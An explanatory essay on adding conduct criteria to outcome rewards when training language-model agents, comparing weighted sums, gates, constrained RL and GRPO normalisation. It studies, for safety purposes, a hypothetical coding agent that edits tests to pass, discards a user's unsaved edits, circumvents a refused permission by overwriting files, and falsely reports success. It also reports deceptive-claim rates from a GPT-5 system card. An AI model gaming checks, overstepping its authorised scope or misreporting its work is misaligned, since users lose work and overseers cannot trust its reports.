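# Rubric criteria on conduct as a constraint on means in outcome-rewarded training

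## What are conduct criteria, and why add them to a reward for results?

Large language models first learn to predict text, and later training stages adjust how they behave. In one of these later stages, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, programming and errands like booking a trip, the score usually depends only on the result, such as whether the answer matches the correct one, the test passes or the booking exists.

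A conduct criterion is a scored item about how the model acted in reaching the result. It may concern whether the model reported honestly, asked when the request was unclear, stayed within what the user had authorised, or stopped when it should have. Developers began adding these criteria to training scores in 2025, as models moved from answering questions to acting on people's files and accounts. They hope the criteria will reduce the pressure to reach a goal by any available means, but the criteria could become one more target for the model to satisfy.

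### Training on results

The model being trained is called the policy because mathematically it is a rule for choosing what to write or do next. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the end result is right.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands, to fix a failing test. The repository, the folder with the project's code, also holds edits the user has not saved anywhere else. The agent might repair the code, edit the test so that it passes, discard the user's edits because they get in the way, ask the user what to do, or report that it could not fix the fault.

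Group-relative training compares several rollouts of the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the policy attempts this task eight times. The outcome reward is 1 if the test passes at the end and 0 otherwise, and the scoring program runs the test in whatever state the agent left it. The group might look like this:

| What the agent did | Rollouts | Outcome reward | Distance from the average (0.625) |
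|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the code | 2 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Edited the test | 2 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Discarded the user's edits, then repaired the code | 1 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Asked the user and waited | 1 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Reported that it could not fix the fault | 1 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Attempted a repair that did not work | 1 | 0 | −0.625 |

Training reinforces all five passing rollouts equally. It discourages the rollout that asks a question and the one that honestly reports failure as strongly as the one that botches the repair.

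*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives one such algorithm in full. For a task x, the old policy produces a group of rollouts, and training then adjusts the new policy to make the following quantity small, on average, over the rollouts y:

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · log [ π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ] )²

Here r is the reward of the rollout, r̄ is the average reward of the group, π is the probability that a policy produces the rollout, and τ is a positive constant that slows the change. The quantity is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by exp((r − r̄)/τ). If τ is 1, for example, this factor is about 1.45 for each passing rollout in the table and about 0.54 for each of the others. The factor depends on the rollout only through its reward, so if r records only the result, two rollouts with the same result get the same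 factor, whatever happened to the user's files along the way.

The same holds for the policy as a whole. Let p be the chance of passing by permitted means, q the chance of passing with a forbidden shortcut, and s the share of rollouts in which the policy takes the shortcut. The average reward is (1 − s)p + sq, which changes with s at the rate q − p. If discarding the edits lifts the pass rate from 40% to 45%, the average reward is highest when the policy always discards them. A gain of one point would lead to the same result more slowly. If p and q are equal, the average reward does not depend on s, and the model's earlier habits determine how often it takes the shortcut. Training discourages the shortcut only when it lowers the pass rate.

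The model need not intend to cheat for this argument to hold. The policy only has to take the shortcut occasionally, since training can only reinforce what a rollout contains. This is a weak condition. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 rollouts per task, and a shortcut that the policy takes 1% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts.

Developers can close some of these gaps without scoring conduct. The scoring program can restore the original test before running it, and it can compare the user's files before and after the agent's work. Such checks make following a rule part of the required result, and where they are possible, they are probably harder to fool than a judge. But someone has to think of each check beforehand, and comparing files cannot establish whether the agent should have asked a question first or whether its account of a failure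 was true.

Until someone writes such a check, a ban on discarding the user's edits is an outcome-neutral rule, meaning that breaking it does not by itself change whether the task counts as solved. Rules like this are the main reason to add conduct criteria to a reward for results.

### Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer

Rubrics are now used to add conduct criteria to training, but they were developed to score answers that no program can check. Wolfe's explainer, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how reinforcement learning on results worked very well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but did not carry over to medical advice or long explanations. The older alternative was to collect many human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict them. That approach covers any subject, but it reduces everything people care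 about to a single label, and the second model can learn to rely on accidental features such as length.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit, independent criteria that an evaluator can check one by one. They trace the word to educational measurement, where it means a written marking scheme. A rubric reward is a training score computed by having a judge, which may be a language model or a program, mark each criterion and then combining the marks with a formula. A checklist is a rubric with yes-or-no items.

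Safety researchers were using written criteria before the wave of rubric rewards in 2025. Wolfe points to Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, in which a model uses a written statement of desired behaviour to produce training data or to evaluate answers. Safety rules change often, and rewriting a document is much cheaper than collecting human preferences again. So rules about behaviour came into training early, mainly to govern which requests a model should refuse and how. The 2025 rubric rewards were instead meant to improve answers.

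Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The rubrics had 7.5 items on average. A small judge model then scored 16 answers to each question against its rubric, and group-relative training used these scores as rewards. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, was up to 7%. Ordinary training on results is a special case of this method in which the rubric has one item, "the answer is correct".

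The checklist version comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, a model looked at several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. The checklist for a request to translate a greeting into Spanish had two items: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it translates the sentence accurately and completely. A larger model scored pairs of answers on each item, with help from small programs where possible, and the policy learned to prefer the better answer of each pair. This is preference tuning on answers collected beforehand, which is simpler than the group-relative training described above. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks tested.

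Both teams aimed to improve answers, not to restrain an agent. Gunjal and colleagues leave tool use and agentic tasks to future work. Viswanathan and colleagues found that scoring by checklist identified the better answer in 71.4% of cases in the safety part of RewardBench, a test of scoring methods, compared with 93.0% and 90.5% for two specialised reward models. They say their method is not a substitute for safety training.

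### How much of a published rubric concerns conduct

The "pitfall" items in *Rubrics as Rewards* cover errors of content, so they could not express a rule of conduct such as "did not delete the user's work". Pitfalls are one of four categories of rubric item, alongside essential, important and optional, and make up 13.1% of the medical items and 14.5% of the scientific ones. Under the paper's instructions, a pitfall should describe a common mistake or omission specific to the question, and in the medical set it has to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". One published example concerns an answer about treating severe acidosis that leaves out the danger of overcorrection. Another concerns the mistake of applying a constant for ionic compounds to boric acid.

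The pitfalls also made no measurable difference. A model trained without them scored 37.2% on a sample of HealthBench, the same as a model trained on the full rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating the mistakes that matter is difficult for a language model. The removed items were not about conduct, so the result is little evidence about conduct criteria. But it suggests that prohibitions generated in bulk may be too vague or irrelevant to change behaviour.

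HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its seven themes, two of which concern conduct as much as knowledge. Context-seeking covers whether the model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. Responding under uncertainty covers whether it admits doubt where the evidence is weak. In one conversation, the user demands a final answer on what is causing a headache and refuses to give any more information, and the rubric awards five points for appropriate hedging. But in another, about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level is falling, the rubric awards five points for not seeking unnecessary context.

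A theme describes a conversation, however, and most items within a conversation can still be clinical. A rough idea of the proportion comes from Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, who grouped the criteria from one other HealthBench theme, tasks on health data, into 29 recurring principles. On a plain reading about five of the 29 concern conduct:

- do not invent clinical information that the user did not report
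- ask for clarification when the task is underspecified
- give no definitive answer that the missing information rules out
- where part of the task cannot be done safely, seek the missing context or answer conditionally, and still do the rest
- point out contradictions in the request

The others cover topics such as antibiotic use, differential diagnoses and the layout of a clinical note. Five in 29 is about 17%, and the share would presumably be higher in the context-seeking theme.

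Those few items can matter a good deal. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model reformats a short account of a child's ear infection as a clinical note. Before training, the model added examination findings that nobody had reported, including a bulging eardrum. After training with the 29 principles as the reward, it included only what the user had supplied. In a separate experiment without any training, Yang and colleagues put the relevant principles into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5. Its score for context awareness, the category that includes clarifying questions, rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while its accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. One worked example and one prompting test are thin evidence, but they suggest that models have more room to improve in how they handle missing information than in medical knowledge.

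*PRBench*, a benchmark of professional tasks in law and finance, has a similar balance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals for its 1,100 tasks and sorted them into eleven categories. The nearest to conduct is "Handling Uncertainty", which covers stated assumptions, clarifying questions and alternative scenarios. Two categories cover disclosure of risks and of the limits of the model's advice. Another covers transparency, meaning whether the model shows enough working for another professional to check the answer. The other seven concern accuracy, correct procedure, usefulness and the like. PRBench was built as an evaluation, not a training reward, though criteria in this format can serve as one.

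*Kimi K2* is more instructive because its rubrics were used to train a released model. Its three core rubrics ask for clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two further rules forbid the model from opening with praise or explaining why its answer is good. The only mention of asking questions is a phrase about using follow-up questions judiciously. The report acknowledges that the scheme "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive, even in contexts involving ambiguity". It attributes this to the rules, which penalise disclaimers and hedging phrases as uninformative, and to the clarity rubric, which rewards a single decisive answer. As a result, the report says, the model may occasionally overstate its certainty.

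Moonshot presents this as a possible side effect and does not measure it. A rubric written to stop empty hedging also lowers the score of a model that hedges for good reason, so a style criterion can work against an honesty criterion. Moonshot did train for honesty in other ways, using a judge that looked for factual claims unsupported by the context and a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

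All these rubrics grade text. Chen and colleagues distinguish output-level rubrics, which apply to the final response, from process-level rubrics, which apply to the intermediate steps. The distinction matters for the coding agent because a judge that reads only its last message cannot tell that the user's edits are gone. But a process-level rubric doesn't necessarily assess conduct. Chen and colleagues say its purpose is to catch right answers that rest on faulty reasoning, which is a concern about correctness.

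Rubrics for agents have since begun to cover conduct directly. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) lists 24 features of work by coding agents. Thirteen of them describe the agent's own faults, including acting on ambiguous requirements, scope creep and risky actions without permission. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), also about coding agents, list harmful behaviour, misleading edits and unsupported claims as suitable subjects for negative items.

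Other methods would tend to filter such rules out. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a language model proposes criteria from reports of failed and successful runs. Under its instructions, a criterion is useful only if a judge would answer differently on the two groups, and one that successful runs also violate "carries no information". This makes sense for predicting success, but applied to the coding agent, it would discard the rule against destroying unsaved edits, because some passing runs break that rule too. If destroying the edits makes passing easier, the rule even counts against the successful runs. Criteria learned from results miss conduct that the results don't measure, so someone has to add outcome-neutral rules by hand.

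### Four kinds of conduct

The honesty criterion requires the model's report to match what it did and what it knows. The coding agent meets it by writing "I changed the test's expected value and did not repair the fault", but not by writing "fixed". The criterion doesn't cover whether the agent should have changed the test. Under a rubric that scores only honesty, an agent would get full marks for accurately reporting something it had no right to do.

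Asking means asking the user a question when the request is unclear and the answer would change what the agent should do. For example, if the unsaved edits touch the same lines as the repair, it is unclear which version the user wants to keep. The criterion has to count needless questions as well as missing ones, as the tuberculosis item in HealthBench does, because otherwise an agent could meet it by asking about everything.

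The scope of a task is the set of actions that the user has authorised, explicitly or by clear implication. A request to fix a failing test implies permission to read the code, run the test and change the faulty function, but not to throw away someone's work. Editing the test is a harder case, since tests are sometimes wrong and the user may want them corrected. Here scope overlaps with asking, because a question is often the easiest way to find out what the user has authorised.

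Stopping means ending the work when it is finished, when the user says so, or when no permitted route remains. The published rubrics for chat contain little about it, presumably because a chat answer ends by itself. An agent can go on for hours, and after ten failed repairs it may try an eleventh or start removing whatever is blocking it. At that point it may be right to report failure instead. Stopping too early is also a fault. The fourth *Health-SCORE* item listed above guards against it by requiring the model to complete the parts of a task it can complete safely.

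A single rollout can pass some of these criteria and fail others. An agent that discards the edits, fixes the code and mentions the loss in its summary fails on scope but passes on honesty. An agent that edits the test and claims to have fixed the code fails on honesty and probably on scope. With an outcome reward alone, it receives the same reward as an agent that did the job properly.

### What to count

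In training and testing, "unconstrained goal pursuit" by an AI system can mean four things that an evaluator can count in the record of a rollout. People who worry about it often describe it instead in terms of motives, which nobody can observe directly.

The first is a rule breach, an action that the user or the system's operator forbade. If the user wrote "do not touch the tests", any change to a test file counts, even if it helped.

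Circumventing a barrier is a narrower and more serious matter than a breach. A barrier is something that blocks the agent, such as a refused permission, a locked file or a confirmation prompt. An agent circumvents it by reaching the blocked result another way, for example by overwriting files one at a time after being refused permission to reset the repository. This is more serious because a breach may be an oversight, but an agent that works around a refusal has already encountered the limit.

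Destructive side effects are losses that the task did not call for and that the user cannot easily undo, such as losing the unsaved edits. A loss counts even if no explicit rule forbids it. An evaluator can find many of these losses without a judge by comparing the files before and after the task.

A false report is a statement about the work that the record contradicts. For example, the agent may say it ran the tests when the log contains no such command, or claim to have fixed the code when it only changed a test's expected value.

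Each of these faults is best measured as a rate over only the rollouts in which it was possible and, ideally, tempting, because an agent can't circumvent a locked file it never encounters. The success rate must be reported alongside the fault rate, since an agent that declines every task breaks no rules and deletes nothing. A training score that only penalises faults can lead a policy to decline every task, which researchers call the inaction trap.

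## Does a conduct criterion work as a limit or as a price?

Developers combine conduct criteria with a reward for the result to avoid the inaction trap, and the formula they choose determines whether a criterion works as a limit or as a price. It works as a price if a breach only lowers the score, because the policy still gains by breaking the rule whenever the result is worth more than the deduction. It works as a limit if nothing the policy achieves elsewhere can make up for a breach. Most formulas in use set a price, including some that look like limits.

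### Sums, overall marks and gates

The plainest formula is the normalised weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues used in one version of their training:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Avoiding a pitfall counts as meeting a criterion, so an answer that makes the mistake only fails to earn the 0.9. Each criterion is worth a fixed share of the total, and a policy can make up for points lost on one by meeting another.

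*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this kind of trade in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to test how each change affected the reward. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore leave out the decision, name one more item and earn a higher reward. These criteria concerned medical content, but a weighted sum allows the same trade with a rule of conduct.

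In another version of their training, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark from 1 to 10. This version did best in their experiments. Such a judge can treat the loss of a user's work as disqualifying, but it can also forgive the loss because the repair is good. The breach still has a price, but nobody has set it, and it may differ between rollouts. Some evidence suggests that overall marks trade criteria off less mechanically than sums do. In the medical experiments, scoring the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of what had been lost on the physicians' criteria.

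A gate pays for the result only if the judge finds no breach. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional, and the whole reward drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their reason is that in a plain sum, strong performance on additional criteria could offset failures on essential ones. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, has the same structure:

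r = G · Σ w_i v_i / Σ w_i

The verdict v_i is 1 if the agent meets criterion i, and G is 1 if it passes every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. Programs check some of the criteria. If such a check fails, the criterion fails, but passing it does not guarantee that the criterion is met.

A developer can also gate part of a rubric. The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that voids its credit whatever else the answer contains. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The group scores are still summed, so a policy can offset a failed group by earning credit on others.

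Gates also weaken the incentive for good conduct on hard tasks. Within a gated group, the expected gain from meeting one criterion more often is proportional to the chance that the others are met. If the group contains "the test passes" and "did not discard the user's edits", good conduct adds little expected reward on tasks the policy can rarely complete by permitted means, which are also the tasks where the incentive to take a shortcut is strongest.

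### Working out the price

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example has a 0.3 chance of passing the test if it repairs the code around the user's unsaved edits, and a 0.8 chance if it discards them first. The judge detects a discarded edit with probability 0.9. Passing the test earns a reward of 1, and each detected breach subtracts w.

On average the clean route earns 0.3 and the forbidden route earns 0.8 − 0.9w, so w has to exceed 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, to remove the incentive to take the forbidden route. If the clean route cannot succeed, it earns nothing, and w has to exceed 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

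| Rule | Average reward of the forbidden route | Does it beat a clean route worth 0.3? | Does it beat a clean route worth 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Deduct 0.5 for a detected breach | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| Deduct 0.6 | 0.26 | No | Yes |
| Gate | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| Deduct 1, with negative scores allowed | −0.10 | No | No |

The gate looks like the strictest rule, but it fails when the clean route is hopeless. It withholds the reward from a detected breach and takes nothing more away, so an agent that is caught ends up with the same zero as an agent that honestly failed. One breach in ten goes undetected, and 0.8 × 0.1 gives 0.08. One version of the *Bank-World* score deducts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and then raises any negative total to zero, which makes it identical to the gate. Without that floor, the forbidden route would earn −0.10 and lose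 to an honest failure. (A developer can also change the comparison from the other side, by paying something for an honest refusal.)

A judge may also flag clean rollouts. If it does so with probability f and flags real breaches with probability d, the penalty has to exceed the gap in success rates divided by d − f. If 10% of clean rollouts are falsely flagged, the required penalty in the example rises from 0.56 to about 0.63.

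*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this correction. It defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion, minus its average score for answers that do not. A criterion's real weight is its nominal weight multiplied by this gain. When Mistral-7B gave yes-or-no verdicts on ordinary quality criteria, the gain averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so criteria with equal nominal weights had very unequal effects. At a gain of 0.71, the price in the example would have to exceed about 0.7.

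Raising a rule's weight to compensate for a judge that detects it poorly can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. Their own method improved the rankings by capping how far any one criterion can separate two answers. For conduct, the drawback of a cap is that it also limits the penalty for a serious breach.

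A long rubric makes the penalty for a breach smaller still. Suppose conduct is one of ten equally weighted criteria, and the other nine are met only if the task succeeds. The forbidden route then scores 0.73 on average and the clean route 0.37. The penalty is one ninth of what success earns, or 0.11 on the scale used above. For the clean route to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 0.56, so conduct would need more than five times the weight of each other criterion, or more than eight times if the clean route cannot succeed. In the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, the largest weight is only 3.3 times the smallest. They asked for rubrics of 7 to 20 items, and with 20 items the penalty would be about 0.05 under the same assumptions. The dilution depends on how many of the other criteria require success. If only one did, conduct would count as much as the result.

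Even a high price makes a forbidden route rare, not impossible. Many training runs include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the policy that best balances this penalty against the reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π_0 is the original model. A deduction of w makes a rollout less likely by a factor of exp(w/β), which is about 150 if w is 1 and β is 0.2. A gate that turns a reward of 1 into 0 has the same effect as a deduction of 1. No finite deduction brings the probability to zero, so a developer who needs it to be zero has to block the action itself, for example with a file permission.

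### How group-relative training changes the price

These calculations use average rewards, but group-relative training acts on differences within a group. In its most common form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

A_i is called the advantage of rollout i.

Suppose four rollouts all pass the test, and one of them loses 0.1 for discarding the user's edits. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.043. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the penalized rollout an advantage of about −1.73 and each of the others about +0.58. A deduction of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the deduction. The algorithm in the *Kimi K2* report subtracts the mean without dividing,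 so the 0.1 deduction would give the penalized rollout an advantage of −0.075.

If only two rollouts pass, and one of them discarded the edits, the scores are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.10, +0.89, −1.00 and −1.00. Despite the same 0.1 deduction, training reinforces the breach almost as strongly as the clean success. With this deduction, GRPO discourages a successful breach only if the group's average score is above 0.9. A policy can therefore learn the forbidden route while it still fails often, and training discourages that route only once the policy succeeds nearly every time.

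Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain the pattern by splitting up the variance within a group. If the reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ a score for the path taken and β now the weight of that score, then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all four rollouts succeed, Var(O) is zero and all the reward variance comes from conduct. In the mixed group, outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance, conduct contributes about 0.002, and the covariance term subtracts 0.025. The covariance is negative because the breach occurred in a successful rollout, which therefore scored high on outcome and low on conduct.

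The outcome also contributes nothing when every rollout fails. Li and Shi argue that penalties are especially useful in both cases, because rollouts usually differ in whether they contain a bad action, and a program can often check for one with little compute. But when every rollout fails, a penalty is the only signal left, which brings back the inaction trap. If every rollout breaks the rule, Var(Φ) is also zero, and the model learns nothing about the rule however large the penalty is.

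One solution is to normalise the result and conduct scores separately before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because adding the raw scores first loses information. If the result and good conduct are worth one point each, a response that succeeds by breaching the conduct criterion gets the same total as one that fails honestly.

In the mixed group, separate normalisation gives the two successes +1 and the two failures −1 for the result. For conduct, it gives the breach −1.73 and the other three rollouts +0.58. With equal weights the totals are:

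- clean success: +1.58
- honest failure: −0.42
- successful breach: −0.73

The breach now ranks below honest failure, but the size of the penalty still depends on how many rollouts in the group break the rule. On the conduct channel, the gap between a clean rollout and a breach is 2 when half the group breaks the rule and about 4.1 when one rollout in 16 does. A rare breach therefore gets a larger penalty than a common one, and so does a rare false alarm.

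Li and Shi also normalise the two channels separately and apply the penalty to the text of the offending action instead of spreading it over the whole rollout. An agent that deletes a file and then writes a good repair can learn to avoid the deletion without becoming less likely to write the repair.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler change, but Liu and colleagues found that it did not help. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls, but its format score did not converge. A format rule is very different from a rule about a user's files, but the result suggests that a secondary criterion can depend on the amplification from the division.

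Weights do not always determine the priorities either. Liu and colleagues report that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often pursues the easier one regardless of the weights. They recommend what is again a gate, counting the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold.

### Raising the price until breaches are rare

To set a fixed deduction correctly, a developer would have to know both success rates and the judge's accuracy, and all three change as the policy learns. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a permitted breach rate instead and lets the algorithm find the price. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the idea to language models, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt it to GRPO. For a single rule, the problem is

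max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d )

J_R is the policy's average reward, J_C is the share of its rollouts that break the rule, d is the permitted share and λ is a multiplier. The policy is trained on reward minus λ times breaches. The algorithm then updates the multiplier, in the simplest version by

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · ( ĉ − d ) )

where ĉ is the measured breach rate and η is a step size. In the coding example with d at 1%, λ starts low, the policy discards edits, and λ rises after every round. Once it passes 0.56 the forbidden route stops paying, and breaches should become rarer. On tasks where the clean route cannot succeed, they stop paying only once λ passes 0.89.

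Girgis and colleagues compared several rules on simulated driving, using a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. The model first learned from recorded driving and then trained with GRPO. The constraints required it to avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction in at least 99% of scenes. On the scenes taken from real driving, the results were:

| Training | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress along the route | Overall driving score |
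|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Gate | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraint | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum traded compliance for progress. It got further along the route than before but left the drivable area far more often, even though staying on it carried a quarter of the total weight. With the gate, the policy left the drivable area about as often as before, but its overall score fell slightly. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the reward dropping to zero after any violation, which leaves little to learn from. The constraint worked best of the four methods, but it still missed its 99% target, and on harder synthetic scenes the model stayed on the drivable area only 83.0% of the time.

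Another test applied the method to school mathematics, with short answers as the goal and correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the GDPO method, which cut its answers to about half the length. Neither test involved an agent with access to someone's files, so we can still only guess how well the method would work for rules of conduct.

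If the algorithm adds the scores before normalising them, the effective multiplier is λ · σ_C / σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of breaches in the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. In the driving test, adding the scores first meant that the drivable-area rule missed its target even with a multiplier near its maximum. In a small grid world where an agent had to avoid lava, breaches fell almost to zero although the multipliers were small. The constrained results in the table come from normalising each score before adding them.

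At any given moment, even this method works as a price. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with λ fixed, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so the problem reduces to maximising reward minus λ for each breach. *SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots, objects that a fixed penalty leaves the balance between task and safety sensitive to a weight chosen by hand. The method acts as a limit because it keeps raising λ while the measured breach rate is too high.

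This limit has three weaknesses. First, a policy may commit breaches up to the permitted rate. In the grid world that rate was 1%, and the multipliers adapted so that breaches rose towards it. Second, the limit applies to the average over all tasks, so a policy could concentrate its breaches in the tasks where they increase reward most. Third, the algorithm counts only the breaches that the judge detects. If the judge detects 90% of breaches, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.1%. If the policy shifts to a kind of breach that the judge detects only 10% of the time, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 10%, and the multiplier does not rise.

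Setting the permitted rate to zero removes the budget, but under the simple update rule the multiplier can then never fall. Every breach or false alarm pushes it higher, until the result hardly counts. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for clinical agents, describes a similar problem with its safety constraint on failures to escalate a patient's case, which are high-stakes errors. The developers expected the multiplier to grow large enough to destabilise training, so they capped it at 6. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, the limit works as a fixed price again.

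### The nearest unblocked strategy

These penalties apply only to breaches that the rule covers. An older argument in AI safety holds that an optimiser barred from one route will take the most similar route that is still open. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. As its programmers penalise each plan, it switches from giving people heroin to giving them cocaine, then to giving them a new drug that is on no list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the original goal, so similar behaviour is likely to score highly too.

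In the coding example, suppose the rule forbids discarding the user's edits, and the judge looks for the command that does so. The agent could instead overwrite the edited files one by one, with a 0.75 chance of success and no chance of detection. The expected reward for doing this is 0.75 regardless of w. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 reduces the expected reward for using the command to zero, but the user's edits are still lost if the agent overwrites the files instead.

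According to Arbital, the argument applies only if the AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search that can find similar solutions. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every close alternative to a banned action. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is safe because anyone can check that no other square does the same job. A computer with a command line is much closer to a rich domain.

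A commenter named Paul replied on the same page that the problem mainly shows that some designs are hopeless. He thought nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a fixed goal and uses improvised penalties to rule out bad solutions. The author thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options, and expected that such agents will. Weighted rewards with penalties for conduct look rather like the design Paul thought nobody sensible would build, at least on paper.

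Another reply is that training need not produce an agent that has learned the value of w or compares routes by expected score. A model that has lost reward for discarding edits may become less inclined to destroy files by any command, including commands the judge would miss. On this view, the criterion works as a price during training, and what remains afterwards is a set of habits. If the clean route becomes habitual early, the model may never try the third route.

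But training is a search, and Arbital's condition covers any search that can find a similar solution. One pass over 20,000 tasks with 16 rollouts each produces 320,000 rollouts, so a route that the policy takes once in 10,000 attempts turns up about 32 times. If it is the only success in its group of 16, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9. Habits therefore protect against the neighbouring route only while the policy tries it very rarely, or while a penalty on one destructive action also suppresses similar ones. Experiments would have to show how far a penalty spreads in this way. The protection would also weaken in a model that reasons about how it will be graded, because such a model is closer to the calculating agent in the original argument.

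Arbital suggests listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A scope criterion already has this form, because it allows only actions the user authorised. Overwriting the edited files violates it as clearly as discarding the edits does, even if nobody anticipated that command. The judge still has to notice what the command did.

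## Does rewarding honesty make models report truthfully what they did?

A judge has less to investigate if the agent truthfully reports what its commands did. An outcome reward gives the agent little reason to do so, since it gets no reward for admitting failure and full reward for a false claim of success that the scoring program misses. Developers have tried to correct this by directly rewarding models for being honest about their work and about how sure they are of their answers.

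### Paying a model to admit failure

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly on tasks that it could not complete. Its predecessor, o3, had sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that training can teach models to do this, because a false claim earns a high reward when the grader fails to detect it.

Some of the new tasks were coding jobs that were far too large, or that needed hardware or network access the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools, such as its web browser, or made them return error codes. It also removed things a request depended on, such as the image a question was about. In each case, it rewarded the model for admitting it could not do the task. Because OpenAI had built the obstacles, it could recognise a claim of success as false. Being honest also didn't worsen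 the model's results, since it could not have completed the tasks anyway.

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. For the reasoning version of GPT-5, the rates were:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a chart whose image is missing | 87% | 9% |
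| Conversations resembling real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

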